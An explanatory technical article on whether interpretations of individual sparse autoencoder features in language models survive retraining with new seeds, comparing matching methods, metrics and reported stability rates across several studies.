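# Why interpretations of individual sparse autoencoder features may not survive retraining with new seeds

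## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does a new seed change?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, label features with concepts such as "legal citations" or "text in French". They also edit a model by switching off single features, and join features into diagrams of how the model arrives at an output. Training an SAE starts from random numbers generated from a single integer, the seed. When researchers train an SAE twice on the same model and data and change only the seed, many features from one run have no counterpart in the other. How much this matters for an interpretation depends on what a feature is and which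 of its properties the interpretation relies on.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP's hidden units are the model's neurons.

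Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes a small case with three concepts in a two-dimensional space, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the projections onto the other two directions are negative, so a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers the concept exactly. If all three are present in equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input. Superposition works as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

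Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues store two concepts along perpendicular directions and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although no information is lost. In either case, researchers have to look for a concept as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. This assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds good support for a weak version of the hypothesis and substantial evidence that some representations are not linear.

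### The autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the encoder computes a longer vector $z$ of $F$ numbers, the sparse code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from it. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

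Feature $i$ has an encoder vector, which is row $i$ of $W_{enc}$, and a decoder vector, which is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$. Its activation on a token is $z_i$, which is never negative. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and its width $F$ is usually many times $d$. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly use 16,384 features on GPT-2, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. (Some papers call a feature a latent.)

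Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises codes that are not sparse. Some variants drop the penalty because their $\sigma$ already limits how many features can be active.

A toy case with $d=3$ and $F=4$ shows the parts at work. Let the decoder vectors be

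$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,1,0),\quad d_3=(0,0,1),\quad d_4=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0).$$

Suppose that feature 3 activates on French text and feature 4 on words for food, and that the activation vector at the token "fromage" is $h=(3,4,6)$. Let each encoder vector equal its decoder vector, let the biases be zero, and let $\sigma$ keep the two largest entries. The encoder takes the inner product of $h$ with each vector, which gives 3, 4, 6 and 5. Only the 6 and the 5 remain, so $z=(0,0,6,5)$ and

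$$\hat h = 6\,d_3 + 5\,d_4 = (0,0,6)+(3,4,0) = (3,4,6).$$

Two features rebuild the vector exactly, with a total activation of 11. The sum $3d_1+4d_2+6d_3$ also rebuilds it exactly, but uses three features and a total activation of 13. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity requirement is the reason to prefer the two-feature sum.

SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original type uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activations times a coefficient. The penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those of features that are plainly present. An SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser by halving its activations and doubling the length of its decoder vectors, so researchers fix those vectors at length one. TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the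 $k$ largest activations for each token and needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations among $n$ tokens, so one token may have a single active feature and another more than 80. After training, a single threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a separate threshold for every feature, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

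According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 type now serves mainly as a baseline. Of the large public SAE collections, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and Llama Scope uses TopK.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces feature vectors but no descriptions of what they represent. To find out, researchers gather texts on which a feature activates and look for what those texts have in common. No team can do this by hand for millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they then gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it for a short description. They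 reported a cost of 200 dollars per million features.

The label depends on which excerpts the language model receives. If it receives only those with the strongest activations, it tends to write a concise, specific label that doesn't fit excerpts with weaker activations. Drawing excerpts evenly from all levels of activation can lead to a label too broad to be informative.

A detection score measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to judge which texts in a mixture activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1. Their SAEs with 32,768 features averaged 0.72. The non-activating texts are meant to catch labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated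 at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an older scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop".

Detection tests a label only against inputs. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score is 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple description, even though its effect on the output does. They therefore added an intervention score, which rates how well a label describes the change in the model's output when researchers manipulate the feature.

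### Interventions and circuits

The most common intervention is ablation, in which a researcher subtracts a feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation vector and runs the later layers on what remains. In the toy case, ablating the French feature at "fromage" removes $(0,0,6)$ and leaves $(3,4,0)$. In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector, $d_i$, to push the output towards the concept.

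A circuit is a part of a model's computation that produces some behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. SAE features are hard to use in such a graph because an MLP and its nonlinearity lie between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder avoids this problem. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation.

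Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to build attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs and the leftover reconstruction errors. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly its decoder vectors, carried forward through the model, line up with the target's encoder vector. One of their prompts reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph contains paths that run from features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of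 the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained. Because transcoders only approximate the model, Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs. The two generally agreed in kind, with some deviations.

### What the seed sets

The seed sets the initial weights of the SAE. In the TopK recipe of Gao and colleagues, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so a single random draw gives every feature its starting direction. A new seed doesn't change the model under study, the layer, the training text, the width or the sparsity setting. But if a training program uses one seed for all its random choices, a new seed also changes the order in which the activations arrive. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by feeding every SAE the same data in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues did so by sharing the sampling seed,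 so any disagreement between their runs comes from the initial weights.

Shared seeds are easy to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that success probably depended on the shared seed.

Retraining only the SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so the old and new dictionaries describe the same activation vectors in the same space. Researchers can therefore compare decoder vectors directly, and a feature that doesn't reappear is evidence about the SAE and its training. Retraining the language model is a different experiment, because two separately trained models have different activation spaces, and the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ in one has no fixed meaning in the other. Interpretability researchers have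 long asked whether separate networks learn the same units, which is a question about the networks.

Researchers cannot match features across seeds by number, because the reconstruction is a sum, $\sum_i z_i d_i$, and does not depend on the order of its terms. If the French and food features of the toy SAE swap positions, along with their encoder vectors and biases, the code for "fromage" becomes $(0,0,5,6)$ and the reconstruction is still $(3,4,6)$. The loss also stays the same, because the sparsity rules select or penalise activations by size, regardless of position. An SAE with $F$ features has $F!$ equivalent orderings, and nothing makes training with a new seed produce the same one.

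In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, feature 12,314 has a label about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. There is no reason to expect feature 12,314 of another run to concern citations. When Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two runs by the similarity of their vectors, they matched feature 12,314 with feature 6,024, but the similarity was only 0.10, where 1 means an identical direction, so the two are hardly counterparts. Feature 1,817, which activates on adverbs of frequency such as "often", matched feature 66 with a similarity of 0.97.

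### Four things that could survive

Suppose a researcher reports that feature 3 of an SAE represents French text, and a colleague retrains the SAE with a new seed to check the claim. The colleague could be looking for any of four things.

The direction survives if some feature in the new run has nearly the same vector. This property takes the least compute to test because the test requires only the weights of the two SAEs, and most studies of seeds begin with it.

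A label survives retraining only if the new run contains a feature that the same description fits. A language model writes the label, a few words long, after reading some excerpts, so features with quite different vectors can get similar labels. The label also doesn't specify how strongly the feature activates or how it affects the output.

The causal effect survives if ablating the new feature or steering with it changes the model's output as the old one did. A matching direction does not guarantee this, because the encoder determines where the feature activates. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, showed this in SAEs for image models by making an artificial copy of each SAE. The copy kept every decoder vector in place but moved the encoder vectors to other features. Each feature then had a partner with an identical decoder direction, but the two ablations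 did not have nearly the same effect in any pair. Shi and colleagues similarly put recovering a direction and showing that intervening on it changes behaviour at separate levels of their six-level scale of claims about features, with separate evidence needed for each.

A feature keeps its place in a circuit if its new version is connected to counterparts of the same input and output features. An edge in an attribution graph combines the decoder vectors of one feature with the encoder vector of another, so a feature can return with the same direction and effect but lose its place because the features that fed it in the old graph have no counterparts in the new one.

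## How do researchers tell whether a feature has come back?

To test whether a feature's direction has survived, researchers compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For decoder vectors of length one, it equals the inner product. In the toy dictionary above, the food feature $d_4=(0.6,0.8,0)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $d_2$ and 0.6 with $d_1$.

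Two SAEs of width $F$ give $F^2$ cosines between their features. To count the features that return, researchers need a rule for choosing each feature's partner in the other SAE and a threshold, usually 0.7, above which the pair counts as a match.

### Nearest neighbour or one-to-one

Suppose that runs A and B have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
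| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The nearest-neighbour rule takes the largest entry in each row, which gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. All three pass the threshold, so the rule counts three returns. Their average, 0.83, is the mean maximum cosine similarity of the two runs. But A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and no feature in run A closely matches B2. If the comparison starts from run B instead, the largest entries in the columns are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.75, so the count drops to two and the mean to 0.67. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the scores from both directions, so the result doesn't depend on which run comes first.

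One-to-one assignment gives each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here the best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00 and a mean of 0.67. A2's cosine with its partner is now 0.30, so two features count as having returned. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would raise A2's cosine to 0.80 but leave A1 with 0.10, for a total of 1.65.

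There are too many ways to pair thousands of features to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of features. Researchers at EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's group, reported in a blog post that matching SAEs with 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

Pairing features to get the highest total cosine does not always maximize the number counted as having come back. For example, suppose two features have cosines of (0.99, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.50) with the same two candidate matches. The Hungarian algorithm picks 0.99 and 0.50, for a total of 1.49, but only one pair passes a threshold of 0.7. The other pairing totals only 1.42, but both pairs pass. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore uses the largest number of one-to-one pairs whose cosines all reach the threshold.

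On real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules and found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found almost the same share of returning features under either rule. For most of their features, the one-to-one rule assigned the nearest neighbour. The exceptions were features like A2, whose nearest neighbour was already assigned to another feature. Researchers can therefore use the nearest-neighbour rule, which takes less compute, when they have many runs to compare.

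### From pairs to a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a score without a threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\bigl|\cos(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|,$$

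where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs of runs. In the example above it is 0.67. The same value could come from three mediocre matches, so the average alone does not say how many features returned.

The absolute value in the formula gives the maximum score to vectors that point in opposite directions. That suits general dictionary learning, where a negative coefficient can cancel the flip. SAE activations are never negative, so a feature with a reversed decoder vector pushes the reconstruction the opposite way. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

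Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates correct features by training SAEs on synthetic data built from a known dictionary. When the SAE had as many features as that dictionary, PW-MCC rose and fell with the SAE's similarity to the true features. When the SAE had 160 features for 80 true ones, that similarity was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because a wide SAE has several good candidates for one true feature and different runs learn different ones. A low PW-MCC therefore doesn't prove that either run is wrong.

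Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test that also compares encoder vectors. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cosines in their data fall into two clusters, one high and one low. Pairs averaged 0.72 when the two matchings agreed and 0.33 when they disagreed. According to EleutherAI's blog post, the threshold is 0.7 because that excludes more than 99% of the features whose two matchings disagree. An earlier research update, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, found a similar split, with peaks near 0.3 and 1, when comparing a dictionary with a larger one.

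Without the threshold, agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is a weak test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens from the language model Qwen3-8B, the two matchings chose the same partner for 85% of features. That share fell to 73% when both cosine similarities also had to reach 0.3, to 49% at 0.5, and to 18% at 0.7. These figures show how much the count for a single pair of dictionaries can depend on the threshold, but they don't measure how often features return under a new seed, because they compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data.

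All of these scores describe two runs at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues instead give every feature its own score, the reappearance rate. They train $N+1$ SAEs, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the others contain a close enough vector:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j\cos\bigl(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the anchor's decoder vector for feature $i$, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a decoder vector of run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Their main experiment has 96 runs, which gives 95 comparisons for each feature. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if its rate is at most 5% (four or fewer).

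It helps to retrain many times because a few runs can't distinguish a stable feature from one that came back by luck. A feature with a 70% chance of returning in any given run has about a 6% chance of returning in all of eight runs, but practically no chance of returning in at least 91 of 95.

### What random vectors would score

A cosine of 0.3 can be a sign of similarity or a product of chance, depending on the dimension and the number of candidates. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine that averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=768$, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, that is 0.036. A feature can choose among $F$ candidates, though, and the largest of $F$ such cosines lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above zero. With 16,384 candidates the best cosine is about

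$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{19.4}{768}}\approx 0.16.$$

A threshold of 0.7 is more than four times this value and 19 standard deviations above zero, so random vectors will not pass it.

Random directions have much higher cosine similarity in low dimensions. Song and colleagues' first synthetic test used 16 true features in eight dimensions, where the best absolute cosine of a random direction with 16 others averages nearly 0.7. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, which is good evidence of recovery, but L1 SAEs scored 0.63, which is hard to tell from chance.

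Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates the random baseline more exactly, predicting measured values to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Liu then compared SAEs with this baseline during training, using a small transformer that computes modulo 113 and has 128 dimensions. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), the reconstruction loss had stopped improving, but the decoder vectors of different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, the mean maximum cosine kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the baseline of about 0.30.

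On one layer of Pythia-410M, a larger language model, SAEs of every width Liu tried reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training. This doesn't mean they are more reproducible than the small model's SAEs, because the highest possible ratio depends on the baseline. A perfect score of 1 is 3.3 times a baseline of 0.30, but over six times a baseline of 0.16.

Liu's result means that features may still be changing after the reconstruction curve has flattened. Two briefly trained SAEs may therefore disagree only because training stopped too early. The abstract of *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern, with decoder similarity within 1.5% of the random baseline when reconstruction already looked finished. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind.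 The abstract also treats scores from pairs of runs as dependent. For example, Paulo and Belrose's nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so the 36 scores carry less information than 36 separate experiments would.

Random vectors are a weak baseline because an SAE might find repeatable directions in almost any data. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this possibility by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of stable features, while that group collapsed on the random one. The recurrence of features in their main experiment therefore depends on something the language model learned, not just on the architecture and the SAE training method.

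### When both runs start from the same weights

The random baseline assumes that the two dictionaries were initialized independently. If they started from the same seed, every decoder vector can have an exact copy in the other SAE before any training. Features that move little during training will then still match, whatever the data contain. A high cosine similarity between such SAEs can reflect both their shared initialization and what they learned in training, and the formula for random vectors cannot separate the two.

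For this reason, the Gemma Scope SAEs, which share a single seed, look more similar to each other than they would if they had been trained with different seeds. Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs, a type designed to be reproducible, to their initialisation and to the metric used to measure it.

If a feature and its match in another SAE have the same number, the two SAEs may have started from the same weights. With independent seeds, the numbers agree only by chance, with probability one in $F$. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and the numbers agree in two of them (2,782 and 1,507). Each SAE has at least 16,384 features, so chance is unlikely to explain this. Their SAEs probably started from the same weights, and if so, the reported shares of matching features are likely higher than they would be with independent seeds.

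Some training procedures restart features that have stopped activating, which can also raise similarity temporarily. In Liu's experiment, restarts raised the mean maximum cosine similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the value for SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring only at epoch 10 would therefore have made the features seem much more reproducible than they were at the end of training.

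### What a matching vector leaves open

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". The toy features $d_2$ and $d_4$ would count as a match, although they are separate features of one dictionary. A new run might also merge two perpendicular features, one for French text and one for legal terms, into a single feature whose vector lies midway between them. Its cosine with each would be 0.71, so the nearest-neighbour rule would count both as having come back.

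Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Stricter thresholds gave fewer stable features and more unstable ones in every type, but the ranking of the types did not change. Comparisons between SAE types are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, which should be reported with its threshold.

Two features can have unrelated labels when their vectors have a moderate cosine, even if both matchings pair them. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, and a language model described one feature as words about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions, code and lists. In another, the average was above 0.8, and both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are single examples that the researchers picked to represent each range, so they don't show at what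 cosine the meanings start to match.

A feature's effect also depends on its activations, so Li uses an error measure that includes them. It expresses the difference between what two matched features add to a layer, relative to the size of what the first one adds, as

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. Li predicts that two ablations will have nearly the same effect if this error is at most 0.25. With identical directions and equally strong activations ($c=r=1$), a $\rho$ of 0.8 already gives an error of 0.4. If the decoder cosine is exactly 0.7, the error cannot fall below $1-0.7^2=0.51$, however well the activations agree. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to the outcomes of real ablations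 in an image model, the threshold for decoder vectors was 0.96.

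## How many features come back, and which ones?

The published share of features that return in a second run ranges from 30% to more than 90%. The low figures come from Paulo and Belrose (posted January 2025, published at ICLR 2026). They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's own training data. Only 42% of the features had a counterpart in the other run. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, the share was 30%.

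Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M with new seeds, for nine in total, and found that about 35% of the features in each run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. The number of features found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would stay unique however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

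Gerasimov and colleagues examined this more closely with their 96 runs, each a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k=64$, trained on 1 billion tokens of activations from the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Stable features, which return in at least 95% of the other runs, made up 52% of the dictionary, and unstable features, which return in at most 5%, made up 10%. For the mean to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must return a little over 60% of the time on average. A second table in the paper lists 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same setting, with no explanation for the difference, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

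Song and colleagues are the most optimistic, concluding that high consistency is attainable if researchers choose the SAE type and its settings well. They trained three SAEs of each of seven types on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 500 million tokens. They measured consistency with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity of features under the best one-to-one pairing between two SAEs. The TopK SAEs scored 0.82. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with 65,536 features scored 0.79.

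### Why 30%, 75% and 0.80 measure different things

The 30% is the share of features that came back in one pair of runs, under a strict rule that compares both encoder and decoder vectors. The 75% is also a share, but it is averaged over 95 comparisons and uses a looser rule that ignores the encoder. The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity with no threshold.

Two sets of matched features can have the same average cosine similarity but different shares that pass a threshold. If three quarters of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.30, the average is 0.79 and 75% of the features pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.79, all the features pass.

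Song and colleagues report part of the distribution of cosines for one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Of 16,383 matched feature pairs, 13,640 had a cosine of at least 0.58, so at most 83% can have reached 0.7. Since the average was 0.82, at least about 54% must have reached 0.7. A PW-MCC of 0.82 is therefore compatible with nearly half of the features failing to return, and also with the 75% return rate that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2.

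The 52% of features that are stable should not be compared with the 42% from Pythia, because a feature that returns in 80 of 95 runs is not classed as stable but would count as shared in most pairs of runs. The mean reappearance rate is closer to a pairwise share.

The two studies still disagree when the model and width are the same. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the features were stable, so an average pair of runs must share at least 54% of their features under the looser rule, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 42%. The gap is wider for features that rarely return. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 9.6% as unstable, while Paulo and Belrose found no counterpart in eight other runs for about 35%.

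The encoder requirement can only lower the count, so it probably explains part of this gap. The rest could come from differences in the training text, the sparsity setting, or where in the model the activations were taken. Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, but not in Pythia. Neither study isolates the effect of each difference, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

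### Width, sparsity, layer and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of returning features fell as they made the SAE wider, with everything else fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of width depended on the layer. They trained SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% in the narrowest SAEs to 8.8% in the widest, while at layer 10 it rose from 3.1% to 4.0%. In the other two models, it also fell at the earliest layer tested and rose at the last. The largest change was at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

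The stable shares fit Paulo and Belrose's result better. In seven of the nine layers, the widest SAEs had a smaller stable share than the narrowest, though by only half a percentage point in one of them. Widening an SAE therefore usually reduces the proportion of features that nearly always return, but it doesn't reliably increase the proportion that almost never do.

A core of features can recur in SAEs of every width even when most of the features in a wide SAE do not. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares TopK SAEs of different widths, trained on the vectors that two embedding models use to represent whole texts. About 73% of the features of a 4,096-feature SAE on one model, and 69% on the other, had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. These roughly 2,900 features would fill only about 2% of the largest dictionary.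 All five larger SAEs also allowed more active features per text than the 4,096-feature one, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a new seed alone.

Sparsity has a more consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they allowed more active features per token ($k$). When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. But a smaller $k$ is not always better. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640, and their TopK SAEs agreed most at $k=20$ on Pythia-160M but at $k=80$ on Gemma-2-2B.

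Features from early layers return less often. In the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4, 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. The unstable share also fell with depth in Gemma-2 2B, from 4.2% to 0.5%, while in Pythia-160M it levelled off after layer 7. Paulo and Belrose also found the least overlap at early layers of Pythia-160M and almost constant overlap across the middle layers, but in their results overlap dropped at the last layer. A stability figure from one layer is therefore a poor estimate for other layers, especially near the two ends of the model.

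Longer training makes more features recur across seeds, but with diminishing returns. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap the longer they trained. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main GPT-2 setting. The unstable share fell early on, reached 9.8% at their standard length of 1 billion tokens, and levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Insufficient training therefore explains some of the unstable features in this setting, but probably not the last 8%.

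### Do ReLU SAEs reproduce better than TopK SAEs?

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They report explained variance, the fraction of the activations' variance that the SAE's reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK is a variant of TopK that trains one dictionary to reconstruct the activations well at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
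|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
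| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active features, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features and the TopK SAE has nearly 10%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the ReLU SAE also reconstructs the activations less well. But worse reconstruction probably isn't the only reason the ReLU SAE is more stable. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly equal explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), and 76% of the ReLU features are stable compared with 62% of the TopK features. However, the ReLU SAE needs almost three times as many active features to reach that level of reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs can also match the reconstruction of TopK with fewer unstable features, as in the two rows with an explained variance of 0.902.

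Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap on GPT-2 for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even when they controlled for sparsity. They cite earlier studies in which more than 90% of features in smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 came back.

Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia-160M, their ReLU SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.47, the lowest of the seven types, while TopK had the highest at 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, ReLU was again the lowest at 0.57 and TopK the highest at 0.79.

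Different metrics cannot easily explain such a reversal. If the average cosine is 0.47, at most 68% of the pairs can reach 0.7, even if all the others have a cosine of zero. In the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with 62 active features, the stable features alone guarantee that an average pair of runs shares at least 77% of their features. The metrics could explain the reversal only because the nearest-neighbour rule, unlike PW-MCC, lets several features match the same partner. Unless the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had many near-duplicate features, they were more reproducible than the ones on Pythia.

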